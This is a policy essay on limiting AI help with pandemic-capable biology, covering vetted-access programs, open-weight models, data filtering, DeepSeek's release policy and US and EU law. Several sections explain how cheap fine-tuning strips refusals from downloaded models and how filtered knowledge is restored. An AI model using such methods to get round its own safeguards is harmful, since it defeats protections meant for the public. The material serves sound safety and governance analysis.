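Vetting tends to admit trained biologists, for whom the uplift from an answer, Δp, is probably higher than for novices. It can therefore reduce the risk only if very few of them want to do harm.

Most vetted researchers certainly don't want to start a pandemic, but one who does may be enough to cause one. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an Army biodefense laboratory and died before he could stand trial. A later review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had already passed stricter checks than an AI company is likely to make.

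A state weapons program could also give an applicant a real degree, employer and laboratory. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Excluding whole countries would keep out some of these programs, but it would also shut out every honest scientist who works there. Even then, an applicant could hide where the work takes place, as some of the scientists in Anthropic's September cases did.

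The inequality for closing a domain can be adapted to a single account. Admitting a user is worthwhile if

b > s × q × Δp × H.

Here b is the yearly benefit of that user's access, and q is the chance that someone who would try to create a pandemic uses the account during the year. The other terms are defined as before. Suppose b is $50,000, s is 0.5, Δp is 1 in 1,000 and H is $10 trillion. All four figures are invented.

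| q, for each account and year | Expected harm from admission | Admit the user? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | No |

If one biologist in a million would misuse the answers, the provider should admit biologists. But q also includes the risk that somebody else gets into the account. If one account in 1,000 is stolen each year, and one in 100 of those thieves wants to create a pandemic, that alone puts q at 1 in 100,000. Most account thieves want money, so one in 100 may be far too high. Still, a provider could lower q more by protecting applicants' passwords than by spending heavily on judging their characters.

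Access can spread easily. More than a dozen unrelated people used the reseller account in Anthropic's September cases. OpenAI forbids vetted customers from sharing their credentials or giving others access to the model through their own products. It also requires participants in its general biology program to report suspected unauthorized access within 24 hours, but by the time someone notices, the intruder may already have the answers. A provider could reduce the risk by requiring a physical security key for every session and limiting each account to the projects in its approved application.

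Vetting still deters some misuse. A person whose employer and real name are attached to every question risks their career by asking the wrong one. This probably deters curious or careless scientists more than determined attackers.

### Researchers without a large institution

A big drug company can easily name someone to watch for insider threats and sign an enterprise contract. A laboratory with three employees may have neither the staff nor the money, and an independent researcher cannot apply on behalf of an organization. Requirements that screen for safe management therefore also favor large organizations, even though a small team can be very safe and a large one has more insiders.

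Access depends on location as well as size. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind accepts only laboratories at American universities, although universities elsewhere may qualify through a business agreement. Anthropic's program began with American organizations, and the company was still coordinating with the US government to admit others. The Nigerian researcher who sought help with a Lassa vaccine would have had trouble getting into either program during its first months.

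Wybitul anticipated that some countries would not issue suitable certificates, and proposed that providers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand in the meantime. This is slow, but it would be better than a rule that nobody in a given country can satisfy. The World Health Organization or a regional public health body could also vouch for researchers whom an American company cannot easily assess.

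The companies have made some allowances. Rosalind Biodefense accepts qualified applicants from any country, and sponsorship may help those who cannot afford the model. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. One nonprofit using Claude for such research studies disorders that affect fewer than one birth in 50,000, work that a large company might neglect. But because these exemptions are tied to grants, they help only the projects Anthropic chooses to fund.

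Researchers outside the United States can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* notes that American export controls interrupted worldwide use of Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic also had to suspend Mythos 5 and, after the government approved, restored it first to a set of American organizations. A health agency abroad would be unwise to rely on a single American model in its outbreak plans.

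### Companies that choose their own customers

A provider that vets users also sells to them, so it loses revenue whenever it turns an organization away. The customers who most want fuller biology answers include some of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI's product lead for the life sciences, Yunyun Wang, told reporters that limiting GPT-Rosalind was meant to maximize use while mitigating the potential for misuse. Both goals are legitimate, but the company that earns money from use also decides how much risk of misuse to accept.

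OpenAI's contract also makes most customers responsible for third-party claims if the customers use their access in breach of the terms. This gives customers a good reason to control their staff, but it offers little protection against a pandemic, since no customer could pay for the damage. It may also reduce OpenAI's own incentive to be strict about lesser harms.

Anthropic has a further interest because it has started to do biology itself. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments, plans its own drug programs and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic says the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, and that its early drug work will focus on areas that established companies find financially unattractive. That limits the overlap with its customers, but to get the best model,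 a small biotechnology company would still have to describe its plans to a possible competitor.

These accounts contain no evidence that either company has admitted a dangerous customer for money or rejected a rival unfairly, but the arrangement gives outsiders no way to tell. A neutral body could vet applicants for all providers, much as certification bodies inspect laboratories for many clients. Applicants would then need vetting only once, and anyone rejected for good reason could not turn to another provider.

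### Testing the programs themselves

Developers usually test how dangerous a model is before releasing it, but the result depends on the version they test. An evaluation of Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on would show little about what an approved scientist, or someone with that scientist's password, could get from Mythos 5.2. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, finds that evaluations have largely focused on standard releases and given less consistent attention to trusted-access programs. Evaluating the biological risks of those programs is the first of the paper's five priority areas.

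Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 before offering it to vetted users, partly through an exercise with doctoral-level biologists. Such tests measure what the model can do but not how well the company chooses its users, which matters at least as much once the safeguards are looser.

An outside team could measure that directly by submitting false applications with the provider's consent, much as researchers once ordered dangerous DNA to see which suppliers would ship it. The team could vary how convincing the disguise was, from an invented institute to a real biologist with a false project, and count how many applications succeeded. It could also take over a test account and record how many answers it collected before anyone intervened. The results would give rough values for q and for the harm one bad admission could do, both of which are now guesses.

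### Answers to withhold from vetted users too

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an arrangement in which models can give selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but still block content associated with weaponization or other acute risks. The adapted inequality supports keeping that block for everyone. A legitimate researcher gains almost nothing from help in turning a pathogen into a weapon, so b is close to zero and even a tiny q is too large.

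Research that makes pathogens more dangerous is a harder case, because some scientists do it to learn which natural strains pose a threat. OpenAI's biodefense plan excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, with serious consequences for society. Even approved users may not use OpenAI's models to design, plan or troubleshoot such work. This seems right for a commercial program, because the few laboratories that could do these experiments safely already employ specialists and would lose less than most users from a refusal, while a leaked answer could be among the most harmful a model can give.

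Defenders can reasonably object that they must understand a threat to prepare for it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, for example, intends to use GPT-Rosalind partly to characterize emerging biological threats, and some of that work may come close to the excluded area. If a defensive project needs an answer the tools exclude, a government could provide it inside a secure facility, for a named project, after two authorized people approve the request. This process would be too slow for everyday science, but few everyday questions would require it.

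OpenAI takes its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research from a US executive order of May 2025, or whatever framework replaces it. A change in US policy could therefore affect what approved scientists in other countries may ask, even if the science and the danger stayed the same.

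## Models and tools that no provider can gate

Blocking, vetting and account review all depend on the provider running the model. None of them applies to a private copy of an open-weight model, and the developer never learns what people ask it.

### What a download leaves behind

Only one of a hosted chatbot's four safeguards, the model's own refusals, comes with a downloaded model. The classifiers run on the provider's computers, and account review needs the provider's records. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but users can run the model without it. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning, and a small amount of fine-tuning can reverse the refusals while leaving the model's knowledge intact. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, from December 2025, describes such safeguards as trivial to remove.

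Release is also permanent. When testers find a way past a hosted classifier, the provider can often fix it within days, and the fix protects every later conversation. A developer who finds a flaw in a published model can only offer a corrected version, which nobody has to install. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually disappeared, but copies still circulate widely.

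Some control over open-weight models remains in practice. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a cloud company, which could screen requests much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But someone who wants to avoid screening can rent a server by the hour and run the model there.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model must also make one choice for every subject. Anthropic can close virology on a hosted model and leave tax law open. If a developer withholds a model from download because of virology, a hospital that can't send patient records to another company's servers loses the whole model, and so do researchers who study how such models work. B in the inequality for closing a domain then covers far more than biology. A developer can avoid this by publishing a model that lacks knowledge of one subject.

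### A hackathon with two versions of one model

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, studied what happens after someone removes a model's refusals. Seventeen people, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, posed as attackers trying to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. They had one to three hours and two versions of Llama 2, which Meta had published that year, one with its refusal training intact and one fine-tuned to remove it. The intact version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the fine-tuned version nearly always tried to help. No participant collected enough information to obtain the virus, though one came close.

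Removing the refusals had cost about $200, while training the model had cost roughly $5 million. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic pathogens, however robust the safeguards were at release. They proposed laws making developers liable for severe harm from models they publish.

Jeff Kaufman, a colleague of some of the researchers at SecureBio, objected that the paper blurred two claims. The first is that publishing a model lets others remove its safeguards, which Kaufman thought the hackathon had demonstrated well. The second is that the models of 2023, with their safeguards removed, already helped people reach the knowledge needed to cause a pandemic. Testing the second claim required a comparison group with no language model, which both the hackathon and the MIT classroom exercise lacked. Kaufman guessed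 that such a group would have done quite a bit worse.

The objection is fair, but whether Llama 2 was useful to an attacker no longer matters much. It matters more that developers still have no refusal training that reliably survives fine-tuning, and the objection doesn't change that.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Never teaching a model the dangerous material should make it harder to misuse. Esvelt's 2025 slides described this approach as untested. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it.

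Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model and filtered out documents related to biological threats for the others. In the stricter version, software removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the ones that looked harmless, which reduced removals at that stage from about 9% to 5%. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

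The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Most of the discarded documents must have been harmless, much as a broad classifier on a hosted tool blocks harmless requests in order to catch more of the dangerous ones.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with an exam on harmless biology closely related to threats. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

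To measure resistance to retraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, as an attacker might, and tracked how its exam scores changed. They ran up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the parameters. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance at 10,000. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the best rival safeguard, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This is a practical advantage because companies routinely fine-tune open models for innocent reasons and could disable a safeguard by accident.

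O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialized chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good training text to be scarcer, since the exam and its documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That scarcity protects less where the knowledge is in published papers that anyone can gather.

The researchers saw no decline in the model's other abilities across 53 non-biology subjects in a standard academic exam, or in tests of common sense and reading comprehension. But these tests would hardly show what a virologist loses, and virologists are the people most likely to miss the discarded papers. No vetting program can give them the missing answers, because the model doesn't have them.

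A filtered model can still use material that someone supplies, however. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented them from doing so. No combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

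How serious this weakness is depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a good search tool could read the same material without the model. The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives that some support, since novices who had already received the relevant paper did no better with AI than without it. But a beginner may need help understanding a paper, and a filtered model with good general reasoning could provide it. The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because a provider could train the public model on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users.

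Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts. If so, filtering suits pandemic creation better than most subjects a developer might want to exclude.

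Later work has tried to make the ignorance last longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the training text and also repeatedly pushed the model away from predicting the unwanted material while it was still learning everything else, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained only on filtered text did. The trade-off between this protection and the loss of other abilities improved as the models grew. But the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size.

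### Tools that design proteins and genomes

Biological design tools produce sequences for molecules or genomes rather than explanations like a chatbot's. A classifier trained to recognize dangerous prose is of little use on these sequences. Users have to know what to ask for and how to test the result, so the tools probably help trained biologists more than beginners. Academic groups develop many of them and publish them for anyone to download.

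Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA from across the living world and predicts genetic sequences as a language model predicts text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, which doctors hope to use against antibiotic-resistant infections. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also excluded a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering training data the preferred safeguard for models of this kind.

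Developers began excluding data on dangerous organisms from the training of biological models before anyone had good evidence that this worked. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) points out that biological models had no testing framework like those for language models, and proposes one. Its tests include measuring how much computing it takes to restore the excluded knowledge, and checking the model's internal numbers for traces of that knowledge that its output doesn't show. It is reasonable to worry that such traces could remain, because a model can learn a good deal about how proteins work from organisms that nobody excluded.

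In a 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes left out of its training data, which improved some of its dual-use abilities. This shows that the exclusion can be reversed. The researchers could not measure how much protection the exclusion had given, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

The 2026 study of protein models addresses that gap. Removing viral data reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, in line with what Rathi and Radford had found in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. But cheap fine-tuning undid the effect, so filtering looks weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*. This is perhaps because public databases hold viral sequences in a uniform format, ready for training, whereas useful text takes effort to select.

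If public data can repair a filtered model, the next place to apply controls is the data. In 2026, more than 100 scientists called for tiered controls on sensitive biological data, similar to the graded safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open, and researchers would need approval for the small part most likely to give a model dangerous abilities. Someone would have to vet the applicants, as with trusted access to a chatbot, but the controls would also cover tools that no company hosts.

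Such controls can't retrieve genomes that databases have already shared, so they would be most useful for data that nobody has collected yet. Their main drawback would be delay during an outbreak. Work on COVID-19 vaccines began from a published genome, and an approval system that held up such a release by even a few weeks could lead to many deaths. A sensible scheme would have to exempt sequences of pathogens that are already spreading.

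### How much time a closure buys

Suppose Anthropic blocks virology questions on its newest model, and six months later another developer publishes an equally capable model with no such block. An attacker can then download that model and get the answers Anthropic withheld, so the block has delayed the attacker by six months.

Estimates of this lag vary. O'Brien and colleagues cited six to twelve months, based on research from 2024. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, put the average at about three months. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months. These figures are for general ability, and the lag in biology could be longer if open developers filter their training data, or shorter if hosted models improve slowly at biology.

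The lag says how long one closure lasts, but hosted models also keep improving. A provider that closes the subject on each new model keeps attackers permanently a few months behind. To see what this is worth, let L be the lag in months and D the number of months in which the uplift from the best hosted model doubles. Today's best open model is then as useful to an attacker as the best hosted model was L months ago, so the share of added misuse that closure prevents is

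s = 1 − 2^(−L ÷ D).

This assumes that every hosted provider blocks the subject completely, and that everyone they turn away switches to the best open model. It also treats Δp as the uplift over the internet alone, so open models count only in s. Nobody has measured D for biology, and the two values in the table are only illustrations.

| Lag of open models | s if uplift doubles every 12 months | s if uplift doubles every 6 months |
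|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 6 months | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the earlier virology example, the tool's answers added $10 billion of expected harm a year and closure cost $1 billion, so closure was worthwhile for any s above 0.1. Even at the lowest s in the table, closure is worthwhile because it prevents $1.6 billion of harm, but it would not be if Δp were half as large. Under the formula, closure is also worth most while models are improving quickly. If uplift stopped rising, open models would catch up permanently and s would fall to zero.

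Some attackers would not switch, because they lack the skill to run a model themselves or don't know which one to choose, and this raises s. But a single hosted provider that leaves the subject open reduces the effective lag to zero. At least some blocked users look elsewhere, as one of Anthropic's September cases showed.

The delay gained by restricting a model is valuable only if somebody uses it to put defenses in place. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. An open-weight model three months behind would have matched it in September 2026, and one a year behind would match it in June 2027. The new American rules on DNA orders take full effect only in October 2027, so on either estimate the delay from blocking Fable 5's answers on biology would end before that defense was in place.

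The lag also suggests that a provider could refuse only the questions that its newest model answers better than any model people can download, and reopen the rest. Once a good open model can answer a question, refusing it on a hosted model prevents little harm, though B is lower too. A fallback to an older model sets roughly this boundary. If Opus 5 is no better at dangerous biology than the best open-weight model, its answers give an attacker nothing new. Providers could test whether that is true, with the open model's safeguards removed, each time they choose a fallback.

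### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing a model

The lag depends on what developers choose to publish, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has been one of the most influential of these developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that open source was an unshakable principle and that even the strongest models would be open, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. The company's *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, published on December 3, makes that promise conditional.

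The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out three levels, based on how a model compares with its rivals. The red lines in the table are the risk limits the company has set for itself.

| Level | The model's ability | Conditions for publishing its parameters |
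|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against the red lines, strict measures to reduce risk, explicit approval, a test without guardrails, and possibly a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

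DeepSeek assigns the level separately for each risk, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still reach L3 for biology. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through the company's website does not cover releasing it for download. Testing without guardrails also makes sense, because a private copy won't have DeepSeek's filters. If an L3 model fails, the company can delay it, publish a different version or limit some of its abilities, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek has not said that it will withhold any particular model.

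Measuring a model against its rivals makes some sense, because publishing one that is weaker than what people can already download adds little to Δp. But the standard loosens whenever the rest of the field advances. A DeepSeek model that matched Fable 5 in biology on the day Fable 5 came out would have been at L3, with a presumption against release. Six months later, the same model might be at L2, where a committee can approve it, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The strictest rule applies only to models at the current frontier, so it might preserve the lag without lengthening it much. DeepSeek would also have trouble telling where the frontier in biology is, since the strongest American models block most biology questions from the public.

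Much depends on DeepSeek's own judgment. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company says it bases its red lines mainly on expert opinion and an emerging international discussion. It keeps the record of the safety margin internal. Its history gives some reason for doubt. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025. This was common in China. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31 models, had published safety test results. A written policy is an improvement, and the first L3 model will test whether DeepSeek follows it.

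### Cyber limits at other Chinese developers

Several other Chinese companies have recently restricted their models, mainly because of concerns about hacking. Ding and Anderson, two journalists, report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it and that Moonshot took similar steps with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI reviewed the security risks of GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model in August 2026. None of these measures would stop a downloaded model from answering a virology question.

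Alibaba went further and withheld the parameters of the full version of its latest Qwen model. This also appears to be a response to cyber risk, but it prevents people from using their own copy of the model for any subject, including biology.

China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Biology is not among the stated targets, but the draft could also restrict overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. If the ministry applied that restriction to downloads, it could lengthen the lag in biology for everyone outside China.

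Chinese officials and companies are aware of biological risks. A national safety framework from September 2025 covers both the spread of open-source models and the misuse of AI for biological and other weapons, though it is not binding (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has said that models will soon have biological and cyber abilities strong enough to do real harm. For now, the open releases continue, although observers have predicted since January 2025 that China would turn away from them (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

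## Who decides which subjects are closed

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which subjects to close, but the question of who should decide predates chatbots. In the United States, an advisory board once judged two papers on bird flu, and a 1946 law made a whole branch of physics secret in advance.

### Two bird flu papers

In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever passed from one person to another, and the teams wanted to know whether that could change. The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before *Science* and *Nature* published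 them.

In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It could not enforce this, but the journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. The officials did not find a workable one. In February 2012, a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization favored publishing both papers in full.

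The board reversed itself in March after reading revised manuscripts. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested, and members had heard more about how the findings could help health officials monitor wild strains. Both papers appeared within three months.

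The board changed its mind quickly because it had agreed to look again and the authors could answer its concerns. Its first recommendation failed largely because nobody had prepared a way to share the withheld details with researchers who needed them. The review also came only after the experiments were finished and other scientists had seen drafts. The government responded with a policy for reviewing such research earlier, starting with the decision to fund it.

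### Atomic secrets and *The Progressive*

Congress took a much broader approach in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all data on making and using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, unless the government released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment of discovery, even if a private citizen discovers it without ever seeing a classified file. The government has since released a great deal of it, but the principle is still law.

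The main test came in 1979, when a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only limit the magazine's freedom to publish. The judge accepted this precautionary reasoning even though the government could not show that the article would lead anyone to build a bomb.

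The order lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found that a government library had put bomb design reports on its open shelves by mistake. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter from an amateur who had worked out much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether Congress could restrict a subject so broadly.

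Secrecy about a whole subject thus failed once a few determined outsiders started to piece it together. The failure did less damage than it might have, because a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. Biology has fewer such obstacles, and scientists have published most of what they know about it. A law that made virology "born secret" would therefore work less well than the atomic one, and it would disrupt far more ordinary work.

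### Publishing once and answering many times

A journal decides once whether to publish a finished paper, and everyone can read a published paper permanently. A chatbot writes each answer only when someone asks for it, so no board could read the answers beforehand. A reviewer can only approve a rule about what the chatbot may answer, then check a sample of the answers it allows.

A bad rule about what a chatbot may answer is easier to correct than a bad decision to publish research, but it is harder to notice. The dispute over publishing bird flu studies made headlines around the world, while usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer or refusal.

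The officials of 2012 could not find a way to give vetted researchers more detail than the public, but a chatbot provider can. This does not work for a model that people download, because releasing one is like publishing a paper. A review board like the one in 2012 would suit such releases better than it would suit a hosted chatbot.

The law also treats government bans and company refusals differently. The judge in the *Progressive* case stopped a private publisher from speaking, which American courts very rarely allow. A company that declines to answer a question restricts only its own product and needs nobody's permission. If the government ordered the same refusal, users or companies could challenge the order in court. American judges have not settled how far free-speech law protects a chatbot's answers.

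### What American law requires

A July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and that some had received detailed answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the police. No American law requires AI companies to restrict or disclose such queries, according to Herald Business, a Korean newspaper that summarized the investigation.

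A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law does not name any subject that a model must refuse, but it requires each of these developers to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises classifiers for biology, switching them off would break the law. The developer could still legally reopen the subject by amending the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

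SB 53 excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form, which partly supports the argument that chatbots only repeat what is in the library. But a plan that a chatbot pieces together from dozens of papers may not be substantially similar to any of them. The public source also cannot be a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained AI model, so a company can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot or a free downloadable model would have given it too.

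Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. For biological misuse, the definition covers only harm that has already happened, so a user's request for a weapon does not qualify even if the chatbot answers it in full. In a pandemic, the state would receive the report after the outbreak had begun.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has much the same definitions and duties. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. These penalties are tiny compared with the harm from an epidemic, though bad publicity might cost a company more than the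 penalty.

Whether companies should have to report suspicious users is harder to decide. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) presents reporting as the main issue in the OpenAI case. A duty to report every blocked question would overwhelm the police with harmless ones, because malicious requests are rare. A duty to report only accounts where a trained reviewer has found repeated and explicit requests for a weapon would produce far fewer reports, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

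### Proposals in Congress

Federal policy is still voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also rules out mandatory licensing.

Several bills would go further. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review covered models before release, including for any help they could give with biological weapons. Developers would generally have to adopt the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. This bill comes closest of the current proposals to letting the government choose closed subjects, because the NSA could presumably recommend that a model stop answering certain biology questions,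 and the public might never learn of the recommendation.

The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that under it, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the danger was near and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Both bills apply to whole models rather than single subjects, but a company facing a suspension would have a strong reason to close the dangerous subject first.

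OpenAI has also called for mandatory rules, including testing, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A week later, the company endorsed three bills on biological data, along with the part of the FRONTIER Act that would place independent evaluators inside leading companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*.

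None of these bills had become law by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and that a Democratic representative is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. But any bill still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

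### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including biological ones. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

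A company can show that it complies by following the *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that fills in the law's general terms. Its safety chapter runs from assessment before a model's release to monitoring afterward. On biology, the Code covers models that make an attack easier to carry out or more destructive. It lists refusals, filters and access limited to vetted users as possible safeguards. A company could meet its duties by blocking questions on part of virology, but the Code doesn't require that or define which part to block.

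The second concern applies mainly to specialized biological models, which may fall outside the rules. The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model partly by the computing used to train it and partly by whether it produces language, images or video. A tool that writes genomes produces none of these. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law for Now* points out that this definition conflicts with the act, under which scientific advisers are to consider models that work with biological sequences.

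The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They report that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The Commission's AI Office has hired its own consortium of experts to study how AI widens access to biological and other weapons. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop the biological tests.

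### Reports that regulators can compare

The EU leaves companies so much discretion that regulators have trouble comparing what they submit. GovAI lists differences in methods, baselines and formats as one of three obstacles to oversight. The other two are patchy testing of trusted-access programs and a lack of information on how companies respond when they discover a new biological risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic measure uplift against baselines two years apart, so the same model could look more dangerous under one policy than under the other. GovAI wants companies to report uplift in a standard format and to state how they will respond when a model crosses each threshold. It also recommends procedures for monitoring a model after release, passing concerns to senior staff and reporting incidents. Some of its nine recommendations would require new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

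An earlier report, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, deals with the safeguards themselves. Its seven recommendations would have companies:

- test safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each kind of biological risk and the false-positive rate on harmless questions
- report how easily people can get past the safeguards, and what the model can do when they succeed
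- assess each version of a model separately, including versions for vetted users
- explain how safeguards will tighten as uplift grows, and how new findings will change them
- open trusted-access programs as models become more useful to scientists, with extra oversight wherever the safeguards are looser

Reporting false positives alongside block rates is the most useful of these ideas, because a classifier that blocked all of biology would otherwise get a perfect score. Companies can tune their safeguards to any shared benchmark, so evaluators would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

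These reports would show how well a company keeps a subject closed and how much that hinders honest users, but not who should decide whether the subject belongs on the list.

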